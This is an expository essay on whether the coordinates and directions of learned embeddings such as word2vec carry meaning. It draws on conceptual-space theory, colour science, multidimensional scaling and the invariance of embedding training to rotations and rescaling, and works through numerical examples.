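# Do the Dimensions of a Learned Embedding Space Mean Anything, and How Are Meaningful Ones Recovered?

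## Embeddings, coordinates and directions

A word embedding is a list of numbers that a computer model learns for a word from large amounts of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so the nearest neighbours of "sweet" include "honey" and "candy". Models also learn embeddings for images, objects and longer stretches of text, and every large language model begins by turning its input into embeddings. The classic program for single words is word2vec. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues developed it at Google and, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), trained versions with 300 and 1,000 numbers per word on billions of words of text.

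Nobody chose what each number in a word's embedding should stand for, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that the numbers "don't have a clear interpretation". Yet subtracting the embedding for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a result closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Mikolov and colleagues had given the program no information about what a capital city is. The embeddings therefore contain something about capitals, though no number is labelled "capital", and explaining where else that information could be takes a little geometry.

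### Three words on squared paper

A list of numbers is a vector, and each number in it is a coordinate. Suppose a model stores two coordinates for each of three invented animal words: wug (3, 4), dax (0, 2) and fep (5, 0). Each word can be drawn on graph paper as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. By the Pythagorean theorem, the arrows have lengths of 5 for wug, 2 for dax and 5 for fep.

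Each coordinate has an axis, the line along which only that coordinate changes. A direction is any line through the space, whether or not it runs along an axis. It is usually written as an arrow of length 1, such as (0.8, 0.6), which goes eight parts across for every six parts up. The model stores no separate value for this direction, which is one of infinitely many in the space.

The basic way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. For wug and dax it is 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8, and for wug and fep it is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15. For dax and fep it is 0, so their arrows are at a right angle. The dot product is larger when two arrows point in similar directions, but also when either arrow is longer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in vectors made by counting words, frequent words have longer arrows, so the dot product can overstate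 how similar they are to other words.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths. It ranges from 1 for arrows that point the same way, through 0 for arrows at right angles, to −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. Wug and dax score 8 / (5 × 2) = 0.8, while wug and fep score 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6. Dax is therefore more similar to wug than fep is by cosine similarity, even though fep has the larger dot product with wug.

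Either measure gives a single score for overall similarity, but we often want to compare words in only one respect. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of dolphins and alligators, which are about the same size but differ a good deal in how dangerous they are. To compare words this way, we choose a direction and project each word onto it, which means dropping a perpendicular from the word's point to the line and reading off where it lands. That position is the dot product of the word's vector with the length-1 arrow in that direction. Along (0.8, 0.6), wug lands at 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8.

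Now suppose that the wug is the largest of the three animals and the dax the smallest.

| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Position along (0.8, 0.6) | Size of the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wug | 3 | 4 | 4.8 | largest |
| fep | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | middle |
| dax | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | smallest |

Ranking the animals by the first coordinate puts the fep on top, and ranking them by the second puts the dax above the fep. Only the slanted direction puts them in the right order, so anyone who checked each coordinate separately would wrongly conclude that the space held no ranking by size.

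### How word2vec arrives at its numbers

Real embeddings come out of a guessing game. The version of word2vec that matters here goes by the name of skip-gram with negative sampling, and Jurafsky and Martin explain it with the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam, a". With "apricot" as the target and a window of two words on either side, the text supplies four real pairs, among them apricot–jam. For each real pair the program also draws some noise words at random from the vocabulary and makes false pairs, such as apricot–aardvark. Every word has two vectors, a word vector for its appearances as the target and a context vector for its appearances as a neighbour, and both start out random. The program takes the dot product of the target's word vector *w* and the neighbour's context vector *c*, and squashes it into a probability that the pair is real with the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Training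 then adjusts the vectors to make this quantity as large as possible, where n₁ to n_k are the context vectors of the k noise words:

log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−n_k · w)

Each correction moves the vectors of a real pair closer together and those of a false pair further apart, in proportion to the error. If the program gives apricot–jam a probability of 0.9, the correction adds only a tenth of the vector for "jam" (scaled down by a small step size) to the vector for "apricot". If it gives apricot–aardvark 0.9, the correction subtracts nine tenths of the vector for "aardvark", scaled down in the same way. The program repeats this across the whole corpus. Afterwards, most users keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors, though some add the two together.

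*word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) gives the reasons for using noise words and two vectors per word. Without the false pairs made from noise words, the training task could be solved trivially by making all the vectors identical and long enough that every dot product is about 40, which gives every pair a probability of almost 1. Each word has two vectors because "dog", for example, rarely occurs next to "dog", so that pair should have a low score. If "dog" had only one vector, the score would be the dot product of that vector with itself, which is its squared length and so can never be negative.

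In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg set the derivative of the training objective to zero and solved for the dot product c · w. The solution is the pair's pointwise mutual information minus log k, where k is the number of noise words per real pair. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For a pair that occurs together twenty times as often as chance, with five noise words per real pair, the target is log 20 − log 5, or about 1.39. This holds only if the vectors have enough coordinates for every pair to reach its target independently. A few hundred coordinates are far too few for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so training only approximates the targets, and it fits frequent pairs more closely.

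For a long time it was unclear which compromise word2vec reaches and why the result should be any good. Asked why the method works, Goldberg and Levy wrote, "We don't really know." *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives a better answer by replacing the training objective with a simpler approximation that can be solved with pen and paper. The simplified model is a fair stand-in for word2vec, scoring 65.1% on a standard set of analogies against word2vec's 68.0%. Its embeddings spread out along one new direction at a time, beginning with the strongest pattern of co-occurrence in the corpus.

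The objective contains only dot products, each of which sums over all the coordinates, so it never uses a coordinate by itself. Rotating the whole space would change the coordinates without changing any of the dot products.

The axes of a colour chart, such as hue, chromaticness and brightness, are chosen before any colour is placed on it. Words can be charted in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin describe how the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues, in the 1950s, gave words three numbers for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. "Heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6. Word counts also have dimensions with known meanings. In a table of neighbouring words drawn from Wikipedia, "cherry" has 442 in the column for "pie" because "pie" occurred near it 442 times, and a reader can understand that number without looking at any other word. Word2vec instead learns the numbers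 first, and people who study the result may name the dimensions later.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When someone says that a dimension of an embedding "means" something, they may be answering any of these:

1. The coordinate question: does a given stored coordinate mean something?
2. The direction question: does some direction in the space track a property that people recognise?
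3. The use question: does the model itself make use of that direction?

If a coordinate tracks size, then some direction does too, because the coordinate's own axis is a direction. Hardly anything else can be inferred from the answer to one question about the answer to another. For size in the toy language, the answer to the coordinate question is no, but the answer to the direction question is yes. The use question can have a different answer from the direction question. Suppose the toy model has one further step, which takes 0.6 times the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second and ignores everything else about the word. Moving a word along the size direction adds 0.8 to the first coordinate for every 0.6 it adds to the second, and 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the move has no effect on the output. An observer could read size off the vectors even though the model doesn't use it. Conversely,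 a model can rely heavily on a direction that nobody has a name for.

Testing whether a coordinate has a meaning requires comparing a category's average on it with the average for the whole vocabulary. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, compared 300-number vectors from GloVe, a method closely related to word2vec, with 110 categories of words that people had drawn up. Words for jobs average 0.38 on coordinate 221, almost the same as the whole vocabulary's 0.37. On coordinate 57 they average 0.44, against −0.05 for the vocabulary. That difference sets them apart but is far from enough to show that coordinate 57 means "job". Across the embedding, Şenel and colleagues found meaning spread widely and unevenly over the coordinates.

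Directions in an embedding space are often easier to interpret than individual coordinates. Grand and colleagues built a scale for size by subtracting the vectors of words like "small" from those of words like "large". They did the same for 16 other properties, then compared words' positions on these scales with ratings from human volunteers. Across 52 pairings of a property with a category of things, the median correlation was 0.47. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost, so a direction built to track a property may not do so.

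It is important that the scales were built without using the ratings, because in a space with 300 coordinates some direction will nearly always give 50 words any chosen set of 50 scores, just as two unknowns can usually be chosen to satisfy two equations. A direction fitted to a set of ratings therefore has to be tested on words that were not used in the fitting. The same problem can affect a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's vectors. A probe can score well by memorising each word's label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, which is to give the words random labels and see whether the probe learns those just as easily.

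Whether the model uses a direction is a simple question for word2vec, because the program only takes dot products of its vectors. A direction therefore affects its predictions only to the extent that word vectors and context vectors both vary along it. In a large language model, many later steps work on each vector, and they may ignore much of what it contains. Finding a property with a probe shows that the information is present in the vectors, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) puts it, but does not show whether it affects what the model writes. Testing that requires changing the vectors and measuring the effect on the model. Elazar and colleagues introduced a version of this test in 2021. They removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much worse the model did at its task. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model needed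 it.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage in training at which a small language model does worse than chance on a two-way choice. A probe found a direction that separated repeated words from new ones, and the researchers suspected that it was causing the poor performance. But subtracting the direction once lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting it four times over lowered it to 0.230. Random directions produced no such steady decline, so this direction evidently affected performance, but not in the harmful way the researchers had suspected.

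Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied the problem in more detail. They started with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's vectors down into 16,384 candidate directions. They ranked these by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 directions in the two rankings had 12 in common, where chance would give fewer than one. Still, most of the directions closest to the probe were not among those that most affected the answer.

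Removing directions from the model supported this. Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap was smaller in the repeat runs, which averaged 10.5% for the shared directions and 5.9% for the probe-only ones, and all of these results come from one probe in one model. They still make it harder to infer from geometry which directions a model uses, because the probe's direction as a whole did influence the model's answers, yet the directions closest to it were mostly not the ones carrying that influence.

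## Quality dimensions: hue, chromaticness and brightness

Word2vec's axes have no names because nobody chose them. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces instead starts with axes that already have meanings. Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, calls them quality dimensions and gives temperature, weight, pitch, brightness, height, width and depth as examples. They correspond to the ways people judge things to be alike or different. An object is a point with a value on every dimension, and the closer two points are, the more alike the objects are. A concept, such as red, is a region of the space.

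Gärdenfors takes the word "dimension" literally, so each dimension has a shape. Weight is a line that starts at zero and has no end, and hue is a circle. Kinship and biological species only sort things into classes, but distance can still make sense for them. On the evolutionary tree, for example, the path from a rat to a whale is shorter than the path from a whale to a fish.

Psychologists call dimensions integral if something cannot have a value on one without having a value on the others. A sound with a pitch must also have some loudness, and a patch with a hue must also have some brightness. Size and brightness are separable, because we can say how big a box is without saying how bright it is. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Gärdenfors defines a domain as a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Hue, chromaticness and brightness make up the domain of colour.

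The distinction affects how to measure distance. *What Are Natural Concepts?* (Douven and Gärdenfors, 2020) describes the two most common measures as straight-line (Euclidean) distance and Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension. Straight-line distance tends to fit people's judgements better for integral dimensions, and Manhattan distance for separable ones. If two boxes differ by 1 in size and by 1 in brightness, they are 2 apart by Manhattan distance and about 1.41 apart in a straight line. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees so that the boxes differ along only one of them, the straight-line distance stays the same, but the Manhattan distance drops to 1.41. Judgements that follow Manhattan distance therefore fit one set of axes better than the rest, whereas judgements that follow straight-line distance, as colour judgements roughly do, fit them all equally well.

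Gärdenfors also distinguishes the scientific interpretation of a dimension, as part of a theory about the world, from the phenomenal interpretation, as part of how a person or animal perceives it. Physically, lights of a single wavelength fall on a line from violet, the shortest, to red, the longest. In perception, the line bends round so that violet and red are neighbours. Measuring the light alone would not show this, so Gärdenfors wants the shape of phenomenal dimensions to come from experiments on perception.

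He argues that dimensions have several origins. Some are innate or develop very early, including the sensory dimensions and ordinary space. He borrows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that a creature to which all things seemed equally alike could never learn anything, so some sense of similarity has to come before learning. Children learn other dimensions later. Until about the age of five they confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the container, and three- and four-year-olds mix up "big" and "bright". Other dimensions come from culture, such as time, which some societies picture as a line and others as a circle. Scientists add dimensions that nobody perceives, as Newton did when he separated mass from weight.

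This explains how a dimension could arise, but it provides no test of whether people use a dimension that a theorist proposes. Gärdenfors acknowledges that researchers have worked out the geometry of hardly any dimensions outside perception, and he considers this the main obstacle to applying his theory. Colour is one of the domains they understand best.

### The colour solid

Gärdenfors (1995), in *Meanings as Conceptual Structures*, describes colour with three dimensions. Hue is circular, so every hue has an opposite, unlike weights or moments in time. Chromaticness, which he calls saturation, is the distance from grey. Brightness runs along a line from black to white.

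In the solid, the brightness line stands upright, with black at the bottom, white at the top and greys in between. A colour's height is its brightness, its distance from the line is its chromaticness, and its compass direction from the line is its hue. The solid is shaped like a spindle, wide in the middle and pointed at both ends. It narrows towards the top because a surface looks white only if it reflects nearly all the light that falls on it. To look strongly coloured, it would have to absorb a good part of the spectrum, which would make it darker. The solid narrows towards the bottom because a nearly black surface reflects too little light for one part of the spectrum to stand out much from the rest.

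The International Commission on Illumination's CIELAB colour space is designed so that equal distances look like roughly equal differences in colour. Its first number is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The second runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the third from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Greys have zero for the second and third numbers, so the Pythagorean theorem gives a colour's distance from grey. This distance is called chroma and can stand for the colour's chromaticness. *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (Stark, Turton and Bujack, 2025) describes an experiment with four colours of the same lightness, including a green with a chroma of √(60² + 30²), or 67.1.

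| Colour | Lightness | Green (−) to red (+) | Blue (−) to yellow (+) | Chroma | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 70 | −60.0 | 30.0 | 67.1 | 153° |
| pink | 70 | 61.3 | −30.7 | 68.6 | 333° |
| blue | 70 | −20.0 | −40.0 | 44.7 | 243° |
| orange | 70 | 34.7 | 69.5 | 77.7 | 63° |

The four colours form a cross around the grey line, with green opposite pink and blue opposite orange.

A real colour solid is more lopsided than a spindle. *Measuring Graded Membership* (Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues, 2016) gives coordinates in CIELUV, a close relative of CIELAB, for the purest blue and the purest green on a computer screen. Both lie about 122 units from grey, but the blue has a lightness of 29.6 and the green 87.8. The solid therefore bulges at low lightness on its blue side and at high lightness on its green side. Gärdenfors uses the spindle as an illustration and doesn't claim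 it is the best model of colour.

### Concepts as regions

Gärdenfors proposes that a natural concept is a convex region, meaning that if two points belong to it, so does every point between them. If two shades count as green, any shade between them should count as green too. He conjectures that this holds for every colour word in every language. Languages divide the hue circle in different places, but he maintains that none has a word that covers green and orange but not the yellow between them. His main evidence is Berlin and Kay's 1969 survey, which concentrated on the most basic colour words.

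Convexity fits the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin over a penguin as an example of a bird. Suppose we mark the best example of each colour as a point in the solid and assign every other shade to the nearest of these points. The boundary between two neighbouring colours is then a plane halfway between their best examples. This division is called a Voronoi tessellation, and its regions are all convex because each lies entirely on one side of each of its boundary planes.

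Douven and colleagues tested a refined version of this idea, in which many shades can be equally good examples of blue. In their first experiment, 252 people clicked on the shades they found typically blue or typically green, and in a second, 290 people helped to narrow down the selection. The researchers could then draw many possible boundaries, each halfway between one typical blue and one typical green. The theory predicts that the more of these boundaries leave a shade on the blue side, the more it counts as blue. The second experiment also included three series of 14 patches running from blue to green, and people's judgements of how blue the patches were supported the predictions. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only two colour words, and people saw the patches on their own uncalibrated screens.

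Convexity is also supposed to exclude unnatural concepts, but it can do so only after someone has chosen the dimensions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. On a chart with colour along one axis and time along the other, grue occupies two separate blocks, so it isn't convex. But someone could choose different axes on which grue forms a single block and green falls into two.

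Gärdenfors treats convexity as necessary for a natural concept but perhaps not sufficient. Plenty of convex regions correspond to no concept that anyone would use. He and Douven later added that natural concepts belong to a well-designed system, one that is easy to learn and remember, is informative, and has typical examples that are easy to tell apart. They cite a 1972 computer model by Liljencrants and Lindblom that placed between three and twelve vowels as far apart as possible in a space of sound frequencies. For three to six vowels, the results closely matched the vowels of real languages with the same number, but larger systems contained more errors.

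Which colours count as "between" two others also depends on whether we follow a straight line or the hue circle. The midpoint of the straight line from the green in the table to the pink is almost exactly grey. Halfway round the hue circle from green to pink, we instead reach the hue of the blue or the orange, depending on the direction. A region can therefore be convex by one standard and not by the other. Rotating the straight axes doesn't change which regions are convex, because straight lines stay straight. So convexity can't help us choose between, say, a red–green axis and one that runs from a slightly bluer red to a slightly yellower green.

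### Turning similarity judgements into a map

Psychologists can build a space like this without deciding on its axes in advance. They ask people to rate how similar each pair of items is, then use multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a map. *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes how a program moves the points step by step until the distances between them reflect the ratings. Researchers usually try one dimension, then two, then three, and stop when an extra dimension no longer improves the fit by much.

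Suppose we knew only the distances between the four colours in the table: 136 for green–pink, 122 for blue–orange, 81 for green–blue, 82 for pink–blue, 103 for green–orange and 104 for pink–orange. Points on a line can't have these distances, but points in a cross on a flat sheet can. The program would recover the cross but might return it at any angle, or as a mirror image, because turning or flipping the sheet leaves all six distances unchanged. The distances therefore don't determine a red–green axis.

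The best-known example uses ratings that the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman published in 1954. He had asked people to judge the similarity of 14 lights, each of a single wavelength, from violet at 434 nanometres to red at 674. They judged the violet to be more like the red than the yellow, although the yellow is closer to it in wavelength. In 1962 the American psychologist Roger Shepard analysed the ratings with a new scaling program that used only their rank order. The program placed the lights on a two-dimensional map in order of wavelength around most of a circle, with a gap between violet and red where the purples belong. Shepard hadn't built a circle into the program, so this is good evidence that the hue circle reflects how people see and is not just a convention of colour charts.

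Such a map is weaker evidence about axes. Douven and Gärdenfors list three things researchers hope to get from one: few dimensions, a good fit to the ratings, and dimensions they can interpret. The program can measure the fit, but it cannot check whether an axis makes sense to anyone. Researchers generally rotate the map until its axes line up with something familiar, then name them. They can do the same with a learned embedding.

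### Fixing the axes with differences between people

J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang found a way to remove this freedom in 1970. Ordinary scaling pools everyone's ratings. Their method, INDSCAL (short for individual differences scaling), keeps each person's ratings separate. It assumes that everyone shares the same map, but that each person stretches or shrinks it along its axes according to how much each dimension matters to them. For person k, the distance between items i and j on a two-dimensional map is

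d_k(i, j) = √( w_k1 (x_i1 − x_j1)² + w_k2 (x_i2 − x_j2)² )

Here x_i1 and x_i2 are item i's coordinates, and w_k1 and w_k2 are the weights person k gives to the two axes.

This fixes the axes because the distances perceived by someone who sees differently along one direction reveal that direction. In a simple example, red is at (1, 0), green at (−1, 0), yellow at (0, 1) and blue at (0, −1). Red and green are 2 apart, and so are yellow and blue. For a person with weak red–green vision, red and green are only 1 apart, while yellow and blue are still 2 apart. Weights of ¼ for the first axis and 1 for the second produce exactly these distances. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, no weights will work. Red and green then differ by about 1.41 on both axes, and so do yellow and blue, so any choice of weights gives the two pairs the same distance.

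In 1974, Carroll and his colleague Myron Wish tested INDSCAL on judgements of colour differences that the psychologist Carl Helm had collected from people with normal and deficient colour vision. One axis of the resulting space ran roughly from red to green and the other from yellow to blue, and the people with deficient colour vision gave less weight to the red–green axis.

INDSCAL works only if people differ in the way it assumes, by giving different weights to the same axes. If everyone gave two axes weights in the same proportion, the map could still rotate freely in the plane of those axes. Researchers also still have to name the axes. But INDSCAL shows that the freedom to rotate comes from having only one set of distances, and that the right kind of additional data can remove it.

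### Are these the real dimensions of colour?

INDSCAL's axes for colour are not hue and chromaticness, because the method stretches a map along straight lines and hue runs round a circle. The table gives each colour's hue and chroma as well as its position on the straight axes, and converting between the two descriptions loses nothing. For example, multiplying the orange's chroma of 77.7 by the cosine of its hue angle gives its red–green value of 34.7, and multiplying by the sine gives its yellow–blue value of 69.5. We could also turn the straight axes by about 27 degrees, so that one runs from green to pink and the other from blue to orange. Each of the four colours would then lie on an axis, at (−67.1, 0), (68.6, 0), (0, −44.7) and (0, 77.7), but that is a poor reason to think that human vision uses those axes.

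Better reasons exist, but they support different choices of dimensions. The physiologist Ewald Hering argued in the nineteenth century that no colour looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish, which favours the straight red-green and yellow-blue axes. Hue and chromaticness suit the way we compare colours in everyday life, as when we call one red more vivid than another.

Mausfeld (2003) objects more radically, arguing in *'Colour' as Part of the Format of Two Different Perceptual Primitives* that hue, saturation and brightness are abstractions that served colour technology and that researchers then mistook for the structure of perception. Three numbers are enough to specify which small spots of light will match in the dark, but a match shows only that two lights are indistinguishable, not what either looks like. Mausfeld suggests that the three attributes are popular partly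 because each corresponds to a simple way of changing a light: choosing its wavelength, raising its intensity or diluting it with white. Even Johannes von Kries, who with Hermann von Helmholtz did most to introduce the scheme, was content to regard it as arbitrary.

Colour is harder to describe when a patch has surroundings. A light that looks orange in the dark can look brown inside a brighter ring, and a grey patch can seem to glow. The colour scientist Ralph Evans concluded that even a patch with one plain surround needs five variables, including one for how far it seems to contain grey or to fluoresce. It is also disputed whether greys form a single line from black to white. Vladusich, Lucassen and Cornelissen, in *Brightness and darkness as perceptual dimensions* (2007), discuss evidence from many earlier experiments that greys need at least two dimensions. Mausfeld's own explanation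 is that the visual system represents colour twice, once as a feature of surfaces and once as a feature of the light falling on them, so no single colour solid could represent both.

Mausfeld accepts that the three attributes completely describe small, isolated patches, so his objection limits the colour solid to that narrow setting but doesn't refute it there. Gärdenfors answered a critic by pointing out that the rival models the critic had listed also use three dimensions. This defends the use of dimensions but not his choice of these three. If Evans is right that there are five, Gärdenfors could add two more.

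Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, reply more directly to the charge of arbitrariness. They follow Helmholtz's idea that hue, saturation and lightness should all be derivable from the perceived differences between colours. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had tried this a century earlier, but according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, his definitions depended on the line of greys, which he never defined. Bujack and colleagues define the grey at each level of lightness as the colour closest to black. If they are right, the three attributes can be defined without reference to wavelengths or lamps. That would make them a principled choice, but it wouldn't show that the brain computes them or answer Evans's point about surroundings.

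### When similarity does not behave like distance

This approach assumes that similarity behaves like distance. Distances are the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that similarity judgements can break both rules. People rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Tversky also pointed out that Jamaica was similar to Cuba and Cuba was similar to Soviet Russia, but Jamaica and Russia were hardly alike. A map that puts Cuba close to both Jamaica and Russia can't put those two far apart.

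One reply is that people switch dimensions between comparisons. They compare Jamaica with Cuba on geography and Cuba with Russia on politics, so the judgements belong in two different spaces. Douven and Gärdenfors allow for this by letting the weights of the dimensions vary with context. They explain in the same way why an avocado is a fruit to a biologist and a vegetable to a cook. This reply is reasonable as long as something other than the ratings determines the weights. If the weights could change freely from one pair to the next, the model would fit any ratings, so it wouldn't explain the ones people actually give.

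*Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces* represents concepts in a space but doesn't use distance to measure their similarity. It compares a large language model's vectors for countries using a function based on shared and distinctive features, so the similarity of one country to another can differ from the similarity in the other direction. The results correlated with people's judgements. *The Limited Place in Cognitive Space* (2025) casts more doubt on spatial models. It used a set of items designed so that no ordinary Euclidean space could represent their predicted similarities, and found that a spatial model distorted the similarities people perceived.

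In 2022 Bujack and other researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that people see a large difference between two colours as smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. Stark and colleagues then tested this along the two lines that cross in the table, green to pink and blue to orange. Their 755 participants saw three colours in a row and chose which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. On both lines, models in which a large difference counts for less than the sum of its parts predicted the choices better than models in which small differences add up.

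These diminishing returns break neither of the rules that Tversky attacked, because the detour is still longer than the direct route. But they undermine the idea of a straight line. By the usual definition, a shade lies between two others if the two shorter distances add up exactly to the longer one. With diminishing returns they add up to more, so no shade would lie between any two others, and every region would count as convex. Gärdenfors's criterion needs a different definition of "between", perhaps one based on paths made of very small steps.

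Shepard's kind of scaling could handle diminishing returns if the shrinkage depended only on the size of the difference, because the distances would keep their rank order. But Stark and colleagues found that the effect differs between the two lines, so no single correction will work for the whole solid. CIELAB and similar spaces are still useful for small colour differences, but their large distances are much less trustworthy.

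### Spaces without human judges

Collecting similarity judgements is slow and expensive. The number of pairs rises from 91 for 14 lights to 64,620 for 360 objects, and people must compare each new object with all the existing ones. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) gives this as one reason why spaces built from human judgements can't meet the needs of explainable AI. Researchers have trained neural networks on some of the judgements to place new objects in the space, but Moullec and Douven (2024), in *Cheaper Spaces*, consider these methods still too costly and too closely tied to the objects in the training data.

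Moullec and Douven propose replacing human similarity ratings with distances between vectors in pretrained semantic spaces. They report that some of these spaces approximate human judgements quickly and at low cost. However, a researcher who has no human ratings for a new domain can't easily tell whether the chosen space is one of them.

An earlier paper, *Words are all you need* (2022), also gives reason for caution. It compared 611 pre-trained models with human similarity judgements of images, sounds and videos, and found a large gap between the two. Methods based on people's verbal descriptions of the items predicted the judgements better, and combining these methods with the networks' embeddings worked best. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, so the gap may well be smaller now, but the advantage of verbal descriptions fits Moullec and Douven's decision to use semantic spaces.

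Even a perfect match with human judgements would not determine the axes. Moullec and Douven are trying to reproduce similarities, which translate into distances, and rotating the space leaves distances unchanged. Derrac and Schockaert had already used data in place of human judges in 2015, when they applied multidimensional scaling to types of places, films and wines. Their spaces for places have between 20 and 200 dimensions, and scaling alone does not label any of them.

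## Whether a single coordinate of word2vec means anything

Multidimensional scaling can return a map at any angle, and word2vec's training constrains the coordinates even less. Training compares word vectors only with context vectors, never with each other. We can therefore rotate or even stretch the space of word vectors and cancel the effect by adjusting the context vectors.

### Different coordinates, same predictions

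Training minimises a loss, which is the training objective with its sign reversed, so it too contains only dot products of a word vector w with a context vector c. Take any invertible matrix A, which is a rule for mixing coordinates that another matrix can undo. Replace every word vector w with Aw, and every context vector c with A⁻ᵀc, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The new dot product is

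(Aw) · (A⁻ᵀc) = wᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀc = wᵀc = w · c

because Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel. Every pair of words keeps the same probability, so the loss doesn't change. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, give this derivation for skip-gram with negative sampling. With 300 coordinates, A contains 300 × 300 = 90,000 numbers, and we can choose them almost freely. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that GloVe has the same freedom.

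Suppose that "king" has the word vector (3, 1) and "queen" has (3, −1). The second coordinate cleanly marks gender, positive for "king" and negative for "queen". Suppose also that "his" has the context vector (0, 2), so it fits "king" better than "queen". The table shows what happens if we rotate all the vectors by 45 degrees, or if we double the second coordinate of every word vector and halve that of every context vector.

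| Version | king | queen | his (context) | king · his | queen · his | Cosine of king and queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0.80 |
| turned by 45° | (1.41, 2.83) | (2.83, 1.41) | (−1.41, 1.41) | 2 | −2 | 0.80 |
| second coordinate doubled | (3, 2) | (3, −2) | (0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0.38 |

All three versions make the same predictions. Rotating the space also keeps the dot product of "king" and "queen" at 8, but the second coordinate no longer encodes gender alone. Both words now have two positive coordinates, and gender is the difference between those coordinates. Projecting the words onto the direction (−0.71, 0.71) still recovers it, giving 1 for "king" and −1 for "queen". A training run could happen to produce a coordinate that encodes only gender, but the loss would be no lower than for countless embeddings without one.

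### Stretching changes the similarities too

In the doubled version, the dot product of "king" and "queen" falls from 8 to 5, while the squared length of each vector rises from 10 to 13. Their cosine therefore drops from 8/10 to 5/13, although the model's predictions stay the same. Carrington and colleagues show that only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale are sure to preserve cosines. With 300 coordinates, there are therefore 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines without changing the loss.

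To find out how much this could matter, Carrington and colleagues took pretrained word2vec embeddings and multiplied each of the 300 coordinates by its own number. They tuned these multipliers to make the cosines agree with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. The correlation with the ratings rose from 0.700 to 0.797 on the WordSim-353 test and from 0.441 to 0.583 on SimLex-999. This shows that two embeddings can fit the training text equally well but score quite differently on similarity tests. The higher scores aren't evidence of a better embedding, because they tuned and scored the multipliers on the same ratings.

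Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in simple linear models used to recommend films. These models learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's choices from the dot products. In one extreme case, an allowed rescaling gives every item a cosine of zero with every other item. In a simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups, three less extreme rescalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items.

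Bouhsine (*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training rather than the cosine, and proves that the ambiguity disappears if all the vectors must have length 1. This is a good remedy if the constraint is applied during training. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after ordinary word2vec training would not help, because the cosine already ignores length, and the stretched "king" and "queen" would still score 0.38. Even when the remedy works, it removes the ambiguity only from the similarities. Rotating the vectors keeps their lengths at 1, so the coordinates remain as arbitrary as before.

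### What could fix the axes

The loss is only one part of training. Some axes could differ from other directions because of the starting values, the rule for updating the vectors, any extra penalty, or later steps that handle each coordinate separately. Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if the model's own computation or training treats them differently from other directions.

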